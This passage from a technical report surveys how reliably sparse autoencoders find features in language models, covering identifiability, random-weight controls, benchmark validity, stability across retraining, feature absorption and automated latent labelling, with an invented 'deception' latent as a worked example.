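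*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a later study that also used SynthSAEBench, found that the latents' directions stayed accurate when many latents were active, but for most kinds of SAE, F1 peaked and then fell as more latents became active. So a latent can point in nearly the right direction and still be active on the wrong inputs. A label may fail on new passages because the sparsity setting was badly chosen, even when the model does have the feature.

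### When only one dictionary fits

TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features raises the more basic question of when the activations determine the features at all. Statisticians call a set of features identifiable if no other set could have produced the same data, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the features.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example in which we can't identify the concepts from activations alone. Suppose an activation has only two values, *u* and *v*, and each occurs half the time. One explanation is that two concepts are equally common, and one always produces *u* while the other always produces *v*. Another is that concept A occurs three quarters of the time and, when it occurs, produces *u* two thirds of the time and *v* otherwise, while concept B occurs the remaining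 quarter of the time and always produces *v*. Both explanations predict *u* half the time, so more activations would never help us choose between them. Yet under the first we could infer the concept from any activation, while under the second a *v* is equally likely to have come from A or B.

Researchers therefore have to make assumptions, and an SAE assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions. This assumption doesn't always determine a single decomposition. For example, if a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the activation (2, 1) has two decompositions. It is the horizontal at strength 2 plus the vertical at strength 1, or the horizontal at strength 1 plus the diagonal at strength 1.41. Both sums are exact apart from rounding, and both use two latents. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so its training doesn't favor either sum.

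In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, given any suitable encoder there is another that reconstructs the activations to within the same tolerance but activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. Two SAEs with identical dictionaries could therefore detect different features in the same input. The theorem doesn't establish whether SAEs trained on real models learn such dictionaries.

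A classical condition rules out the problem. It is called the restricted isometry property, and it requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every list of strengths *z* with at most *k* entries that aren't zero. *D* is the dictionary, *Dz* is the reconstruction, and δ is a small number. Roughly, any *k* directions in the dictionary must be nearly at right angles, so that no combination of them comes close to cancelling out.

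If the condition holds for 2*k* directions with δ below 1, two different lists, each with at most *k* active latents, cannot give the same reconstruction. If they did, subtracting one list from the other would give a combination of at most 2*k* directions that cancels completely, which the condition rules out. The three-direction dictionary fails because 1.41 times the diagonal, minus the horizontal and the vertical, is zero.

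A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents has too many sets of directions to check them all, so Nelson and colleagues propose checking only the sets that matter for the data. Each set combines the latents active on one input with those active on another, and the condition must hold for every such set that occurs. They prove that an SAE's strengths are nearly identifiable when its dictionary meets this approximate condition. The proof also requires that the features occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together, and that the reconstruction is good enough.

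They report that dictionaries learned in practice satisfy the approximate condition. They also made small changes to TopK, such as allowing negative strengths, because SAEs otherwise use two latents to represent a direction and its opposite. The new versions were more stable across training runs and had lower reconstruction error.

Nelson and colleagues define an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and strengths. They leave true features out of the definition because nobody can observe them in a real model. If runs disagree, at most one can be right, so agreement is a prerequisite for finding the true features. But as with the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues, a unique dictionary doesn't establish that the model uses the features in it.

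### Dictionaries with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues had to use controls. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with three kinds of SAE in which some part stayed random.

In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary's directions are random and fixed, so training can only adjust when each latent is active and how strongly. In the *frozen encoder*, fixed random weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent, and training adjusts the thresholds and the directions. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

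They compared the SAEs on four measures. Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs the model's activations. For interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which passages activate it. Sparse probing tests how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from one latent or a few. For causal editing, they replace some of the latent values for "Paris" in a statement such as "Paris is in France" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

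Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls "match" fully trained SAEs. They report scores of 0.79 for the controls and 0.85 for the trained SAEs on explained variance, 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Their detailed results for BatchTopK, with about 160 latents active at once, are less uniform. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

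| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing but did noticeably worse on probing. Both fully frozen controls did much worse than the trained SAE on reconstruction. On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 against 0.90 for the trained SAE, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

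### How random the controls are

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest overall and is also the least random of the three. If a direction of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, the part at right angles to it has length √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, and training can point that part anywhere.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 1 in 10<sup>315</sup> that at least one latent can turn to point exactly along a given true feature. But a latent can always turn part of the way. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is almost at right angles to any given feature, so the latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whichever feature it turns towards. That is within the range Chanin's study found for ordinary trained SAEs, whose latents had an average cosine of 0.56 to 0.79 with the true features of SynthSAEBench.

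They also tried tighter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which leaves a free part of length 0.31, the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the score for probing with one latent fell from 0.659 to 0.637. This is better evidence for their view than the original comparison, because the directions have much less room to learn. But when the directions couldn't move at all, explained variance fell from 0.691 to 0.430 and causal editing from 0.681 to 0.562. Small learned adjustments apparently accounted for much of the performance, so it would be misleading to call the soft-frozen directions random.

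Even the frozen decoder contains some information about the data. For the version in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so directions in which activations vary a lot were more likely to appear. When they drew the directions uniformly, explained variance was 0.430 instead of 0.570.

### What the scores can distinguish

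A control's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless SAE would get. On probing, a useless SAE would get 0.5, the accuracy of guessing. The causal editing score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, so it would also average about 0.5.

One of the controls for Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, is close to such a useless SAE. It explained none of the variance and its probing scores were exactly at chance, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same kind. Every causal editing score on Llama and on a later layer of Gemma was between 0.48 and 0.54, so the similarity between controls and trained SAEs there means very little. At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.720, while the frozen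 decoder scored 0.554, only slightly better than doing nothing.

Probing with one latent gives Korznikov and colleagues much stronger support. Among the JumpReLU SAEs, the one with its decoder frozen at uniformly random directions scored 0.702, and the fully trained one scored 0.704. They point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A good score on this test is therefore almost no evidence that the SAE learned meaningful directions. With five latents the gap was wider, with the frozen-decoder SAE scoring 0.771 and the fully trained one 0.843.

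Some of the smaller gaps could be noise. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same Gemma SAE, varying only the random choices made during evaluation. He estimates that the difference between two single scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.035 for one-latent probing or 0.012 for five-latent probing. So the frozen decoder's deficit of 0.029 with one latent could be noise, but its deficit of 0.052 with five probably isn't. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because they come from a different SAE and don't include the variation between training runs.

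Korznikov and colleagues tested the differences statistically across two models and three layers. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the controls are equally good. Overall, SAEs with random parts do surprisingly well on several measures, but trained SAEs are usually better.

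Their conclusion is more cautious than "match" suggests. They describe the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and they don't claim to know why the controls do so well. They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train all three controls on the same data, repeat the training where possible, and report the gap on each measure separately.

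### Language models with random weights

Another kind of control trains the SAE as usual but removes what the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations, using models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. Another randomized the embeddings too, and a third used the model's original weights from before training.

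In another control, they replaced every token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise. The same word never had the same representation twice, so latents had nothing consistent to track.

In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The random versions did relatively worse in small models. An SAE can therefore produce thousands of latents with accurate descriptions from a model that has learned nothing.

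Heap and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that language is already sparse before the model processes it, since any particular word or topic appears only occasionally, and random layers preserve this structure. If an activation is the sum of directions *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on, with strengths *z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then multiplying it by any matrix of weights *W* gives

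$$W(z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots) = z_1 (W d_1) + z_2 (W d_2) + \dots$$

The directions change but the strengths don't. If few features were active before the multiplication, few are active afterwards, and on the same inputs.

The other possibility is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on its outputs. Before passing through the network, data built from sparse features was much easier to describe sparsely than featureless noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network had introduced some of the apparent structure. They found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more.

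The noise control limits how much sparsity alone can explain, because its latents were not interpretable even though its activations passed through a full trained model. Consistent word representations also seem to be necessary. A random model has them because the same word always enters it as the same list of numbers.

This fits the one clear difference Heap and colleagues found between trained and random models. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models most latents stayed tied to one token or a handful, so their labels could be accurate but described only the input. A high spread doesn't by itself show abstraction, because the noise control also had a consistently high spread and its latents were meaningless.

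Heap and colleagues accept that a random network still does something to its input, and that the SAE may be describing this correctly. They also say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and they cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models. They suspect that language is different because its useful concepts are already sparse in the text, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. A comparison with a random model is therefore most useful for testing claims that a latent represents something more abstract than a word.

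### Checking the benchmarks against known features

If random controls can score well, the benchmarks themselves need testing. Chanin tested three of them by adapting them to SynthSAEBench. He scored 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one, whose directions and strengths were copied from the true features. A good benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first.

Spurious correlation removal, one of the three, failed this test. This benchmark starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, for example because all the doctors in its training data were men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the latents connected with gender. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Another benchmark, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether ablating the latents for one category damages the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for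 other categories. At the standard setting, its scores were essentially uncorrelated with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. When Chanin applied the two benchmarks to SAEs trained on Gemma and ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on. He recommends that researchers stop using both benchmarks.

Sparse probing did better. For features that the SAEs had room to learn, its scores correlated with the accuracy of the directions at 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But the scores stop being informative well before the SAEs are perfect. With 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, including SAEs whose average cosine with the true directions was only 0.56.

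Chanin couldn't check interpretability or causal editing this way because both need real text or a real language model. The soft-frozen decoder came closest to a fully trained SAE on these two measures.

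## Checking whether the same features come back

An SAE's training starts from random values. If a latent corresponds to something the model represents, SAEs trained with different starting values, dictionary sizes or training text should learn it too. Researchers have varied all three and found that many latents come back but many don't. They disagree about what the missing ones mean.

### Pairing up the latents

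The latents in an SAE have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling them would make the SAE's weights look very different without changing what it does. So researchers have to pair the latents up before they can compare two SAEs:

1. Train a second SAE on the same activations with a new random seed, which sets the starting values. To test size or data instead, change the number of latents or the text.
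2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other.
3. Give each latent its own partner, choosing the pairs so that the average similarity is as high as possible.
4. Count the pairs whose similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

A simpler method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour, so several latents can share a partner. The choice of method rarely makes much difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found that they matched almost exactly the same latents.

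A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.08. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two directions the same, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The merged latent for dogs in the previous section had a cosine of 0.71 with the true "dog" direction, so this procedure would count the incorrect latent and the true direction as a match.

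### The "deception" latent in four retrainings

Suppose the researchers in the invented "deception" example retrain their SAE four times with new seeds. The latent's best matches in the four new SAEs have cosine similarities of 0.91, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.52 (also invented), so three of the four pass the 0.7 threshold.

This is decent evidence that the direction isn't an accident of one set of starting values. Even 0.52 is much closer than the best random direction would be, so the claim passes the weaker test the researchers set earlier. But only two retrainings would pass at a threshold of 0.8, so the researchers need to choose the threshold before they see the results.

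Four retrainings also give only a rough estimate of how often the latent comes back, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. The matches may also differ from one another. Two directions with cosines of 0.91 and 0.74 to the original could have a cosine of only 0.39 with each other if they deviate from it in opposite directions, so comparing the retrained latents with each other is also worthwhile.

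The claim was also that the new latent would be active on the same passages, and comparing directions doesn't check this. Nothing here supports calling it a "deception" latent, because it would come back just as reliably if it tracked any invented or false statement. It could also come back every time even if the model's later layers never used it.

### New seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama-3-8B, 30% were shared.

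They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the curve suggested it would level off above zero.

Some of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model that used this description to predict where the latent was active scored 0.865, while the average for all latents was 0.72. The latent's partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, was active on short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, and shared latents had better descriptions on average. Still, the example shows that someone who trains one SAE can easily miss features that another would have found.

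They conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses. The result is strong evidence against getting a complete list from one SAE, but its implications for a particular latent are less clear. Suppose a model has 100,000 equally useful features and each SAE has room for 30,000. If each SAE learned a random subset, two SAEs would share about 30% of their latents even if every latent in both were correct.

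How often latents come back also depends on the training method. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE on GPT-2, counting a latent as unstable if it came back in at most 5% of retrainings. In a TopK SAE, 9.8% of the latents were unstable. In an SAE with a penalty on total strength and about as many active latents, only 0.3% were, but its reconstruction was worse, with an explained variance of 0.833 instead of 0.892.

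In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) improved both at once by adding a constraint. Suppose an activation is exactly *a* times a latent's direction *d*, and the latent's encoder weights are *e*. Ignoring constant terms, the latent's strength is *a*(*e*·*d*) and the decoder returns *a*(*e*·*d*)*d*, which equals the original activation only if *e*·*d* = 1. Ordinary training doesn't constrain *e*·*d*, and for many latents it ends up near zero. Brzozowski and Chung fix it at 1 for every latent, and their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B agreed more closely across seeds. So at least some of the disagreement between ordinary SAEs comes from the training method.

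Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading if they had the same starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They think an earlier study's success in matching latents between SAEs from neighbouring layers in that collection probably depended on the shared seed. Brzozowski and Chung, citing their own related work, report that Archetypal SAEs, which other researchers had proposed for their stability, were stable because every run had the same starting point.

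Even genuine agreement between runs is limited evidence that the model uses the features. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. It uses no random seed, so it returns the same directions every time on the same data, apart from their signs, but this is no reason to think that the model computes with them.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the dictionary in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma-2-2B. They define canonical units as a set that is unique (no different set could replace it), complete (nothing could be added to it) and atomic (its members can't be broken down further).

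To test completeness, they developed a method called stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing that information, and they call the latent *novel*. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and now includes it twice. They call this a *reconstruction* latent and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity, because they had found that GPT-2 latents with no match above 0.7 tended to reduce the error.

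For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest directions in the 768-latent SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to it. On inputs that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was evidently missing something, as expected with fewer latents.

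The evidence about atomicity is more surprising, because some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if the larger SAE had combined them, much like the latents for blue squares and red circles in the Apollo example. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's directions instead of a model's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, and they used it to break down the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE into about four parts each.

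A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and they advise choosing a size that suits the task.

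The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest might include whatever is specific to Einstein. A model could also have a single Einstein feature whose direction lies near those for science and Germany because the topics are related. So the result shows that the directions overlap in an orderly way, but it doesn't establish that the model builds "Einstein" out of those parts. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether canonical units exist, and that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

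### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents sometimes replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on Gemma-2-2B's activations and looked for the latents closest to that classifier.

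One SAE had two latents for the letter L, one active on lowercase and the other on uppercase. This kind of splitting does little harm, because the two latents together still cover the letter and the division between them is easy to see.

They also found a less visible problem in another SAE. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short", even though the model could spell "short" and the classifier handled it correctly. A latent for the word "short" itself was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as the main latent was on other words, so it contributed roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction.

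Ablating the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the latent's direction that pointed along the classifier, ablating the latent had almost no effect. They call this feature absorption because the narrow "short" latent has absorbed the broad "starts with S" feature. This is the "dog" and "animal" problem in a real language model, since the word "short" always starts with S, just as a dog is always an animal.

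An experiment with four artificial features reproduced absorption. The sparse autoencoder learned all four correctly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them could occur only alongside another.

This is a serious problem for the matching procedure, because two SAEs could learn identical "starts with S" directions while one latent fails to activate on "short" and the other on "snake". In the invented example, the two "deception" latents could have a cosine of 0.91 even if one is inactive on insurance fraud because a narrower latent covers it. Researchers need to compare which inputs activate the latents, as well as the latents' directions.

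Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with more latents or with fewer latents active at once. They doubt that adjusting either setting will solve the problem.

### The atomic theory

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues gave the best reply so far to these findings. They argue that we should expect unstable and split latents from SAEs that are too small or have the wrong sparsity, even if every model has one true set of features.

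They postulate the version of the linear representation hypothesis given at the start, in which each input activates at most *K* of the *M* directions. These directions and their strengths are the atoms.

The uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that describes every input exactly. If the other dictionary has the same size and uses at most *K* directions per input, it must be identical to the atoms. No such dictionary can use fewer than *K* directions on every input, and one with even one fewer direction in total must use at least 2*K* on some input. The theorem assumes that all combinations of *K* atoms occur, with widely varying strengths, which no real collection of text could provide.

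An actual SAE is smaller than the full set of atoms and reconstructs its data imperfectly, so Peng and colleagues also prove a recovery principle. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that atom *i* is active on an input, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. An SAE with *m* latents that reconstructs nearly as well as possible will recover atom *i* if

$$p_i \ge C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M)$$

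where *C* is a constant. The sum in brackets is the total frequency of the atoms that the dictionary has no room for. A larger dictionary leaves out less, so the threshold falls and rarer atoms qualify. SAEs of increasing size should therefore learn the same common atoms and keep adding rarer ones. This again requires the right number of active latents, and no two atoms may always occur together.

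Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, which programs can compare with the lists for other texts. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts.

Their first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE will have matches in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron matched a direction in all five larger SAEs, with a cosine of at least 0.7. When they compared activity instead of direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. For Gemini they also retrained three of the SAEs with one new seed each:

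| Latents in the SAE | Matched after retraining with a new seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The percentages in the last column aren't quite comparable with each other, because a latent in the smallest SAE needs a match in eight larger SAEs and a latent in the 32,768 SAE needs one in only two. The middle column is more informative. The share of latents that come back after retraining falls steeply as the dictionary grows, as Paulo and Belrose found, but the number rises from 470 to almost 18,000. We would expect this from the recovery principle if larger SAEs add rare atoms that they can't recover reliably. The exact percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

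They also predict that SAEs trained on different data will share latents. To test this, they trained SAEs on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across collections. For principal components, the highest figure was 15% and most were close to zero.

The last prediction is that a broad latent may disappear as the dictionary grows, but should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad feature and the narrow ones within it. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that tracked places, biological species and the first letters of words. On average, the best latents for both broad and narrow categories were in the two largest SAEs.

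For example, the 512-latent SAE had a latent for words starting with A, which was active on 96% of words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". With 2,048 latents, separate "ab" and "ap" latents appeared, and the A latent was active on only 24% and 34% of these words. With 131,072 latents, the A latent was back, active on 95% and 93%, alongside the narrower ones.

Peng and colleagues compare the mixed latents in smaller SAEs to molecules. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate latents for these.

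### How far the reply goes

These results weaken the claim that larger SAEs just replace broad latents with narrower ones. They are weaker evidence about the atoms themselves, partly because the theory doesn't predict a particular percentage. The constant *C* is unknown, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*th atom falls as 1/*i*², quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered. The theory is therefore consistent with the 70% persistence observed, but it would also have been consistent with 30%. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, however, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

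In their work on hierarchies, Peng and colleagues varied sparsity along with SAE size, allowing 32 active latents in the smallest SAEs and 128 in the largest. When they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the A latent no longer disappeared and returned. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

This could also explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs had 35 to 44 active latents on average at every size. A larger dictionary has more features available for each input, but if it can't activate more latents, training can favor merging those features. The two teams also start from opposite assumptions about which latents are basic, so neither analysis can show which set is right. Leask and colleagues broke down a large SAE's latents into parts like those of a small one, while Peng and colleagues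 treated the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms and broke down the small SAEs' latents into those.

A bigger limitation is that Peng and colleagues tested embedding models. An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer uses it. The results can show that a feature is present in the output, but not that it is a unit of computation in the sense used here. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream, the running total that a language model's layers read from and add to, as a natural next place to test the theory. The hope that large enough SAEs will avoid absorption is still untested there, and that is the most important place to test it because Chanin and colleagues' examples of absorption come from the residual stream.

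The stability might also come from the text. Principal components aren't a very good control, because they must be at right angles to one another and can rotate a lot when the data change a little. Despite their poor agreement, any sparse method might still find the same patterns in similar text. Peng and colleagues also matched latents between the two embedding models and found that the activity of about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents had a correlation of at least 0.7 across the models. These could be atoms that the two models share, or subjects that recur in the texts that both SAEs trained on.

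A better control uses the same text but a model that has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, few of the latents reliably came back, whereas a large share of the trained GPT-2's latents did. Some of the random model's latents still had good descriptions, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments, so checking repeatability revealed a problem that the descriptions alone would have missed. This is good evidence that sparse patterns in text aren't enough to make latents stable, at least in GPT-2.

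Finding the same latents with every seed isn't evidence that the model uses them. A model learns during training which things occur together, and its activations reflect this whether or not a later layer reads the direction an SAE finds. The drawing network from the start of the report is also trained, and an SAE would probably find its unused "giraffe" direction with every seed.

### When single latents don't come back

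Gerasimov and colleagues also studied the latents that fail to return. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match for each latent. They call a latent stable if it came back in at least 95% of the SAEs. About 52% of the latents were stable, and about 10% were unstable.

The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and they tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out either some stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity. Leaving out the stable latents damaged the model's predictions much more. This is partly expected,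 because training strongly pushes every SAE to learn the directions that contribute most to the reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues think many of the unstable latents are different descriptions of the same thing rather than noise. Suppose some of a model's activations vary within a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane with at most two active latents. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of the latents match even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

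They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 came back only about a quarter of the time, but they covered a similar region in each SAE.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one SAE likewise covered much the same region as those of another. But that region takes up 59% to 65% of the available dimensions by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Even a random region with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of the squared length of any direction, so we would expect considerable overlap by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one way instability can arise, but haven't proved that it accounts for every unstable latent.

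If they are right about a given group of latents, the whole region is a better candidate for a unit than any one direction in it. The retraining that reached only 0.52 in the invented "deception" example may be a case of this. The researchers could check by rebuilding the original direction from two or three latents in that SAE. They should also try this with random directions, because with 16,384 latents, some combination will always come fairly close to any direction.

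## Testing whether the label is right

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, far more than people can label by hand, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another score them. A high score means the label helped the second model tell texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. How strongly a high score supports the label depends on which texts the researchers put in the test.

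### How automated labelling works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and save passages on which the latent is active, marking the tokens that activate it.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what they share. This becomes the label.
3. Give the label and some new passages to another language model, the scorer, and have it predict which passages activate the latent.
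4. Compare the predictions with the latent's actual activity.

The passages in step 3 have to be new, because the explainer wrote the label to fit the old ones.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two common ways of scoring. In OpenAI's 2023 method, the scorer guesses a strength from 0 to 10 for every token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the actual strengths. The research group EleutherAI introduced a method in 2024 in which the scorer only answers yes or no for each passage. Processing 1.5 million latents this way costs about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

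### What the score can miss

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no scoring and randomly selected the passages that don't activate the latent. These might be recipes or football reports. Suppose a latent tracks deception, but its label is "any invented or false statement". The label correctly predicts that the latent is active on lies and inactive on recipes, so it scores well despite being too broad. Exposing this error requires near misses, such as short stories and honest mistakes, which fit the label but aren't deceptive.

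One latent in their study was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. The label "words starting with 'sta'" would fit almost everything except that one common word. An expert noticed the exception only by reading the two latents' passages side by side.

A label can also be too narrow. If a latent is strongly active on lies and weakly active on every short story, the label "deception" will score well when the test uses only the passages that activate the latent most strongly. Kim and colleagues avoided this by dividing each latent's activating passages into four bands of strength and taking five passages from each band.

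Random sampling causes a different problem when a latent is rarely active. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up one token in 10,000. A random test set will probably contain neither, so a scorer that always answers "inactive" gets everything right, and a label that mentions only Socrates looks perfect.

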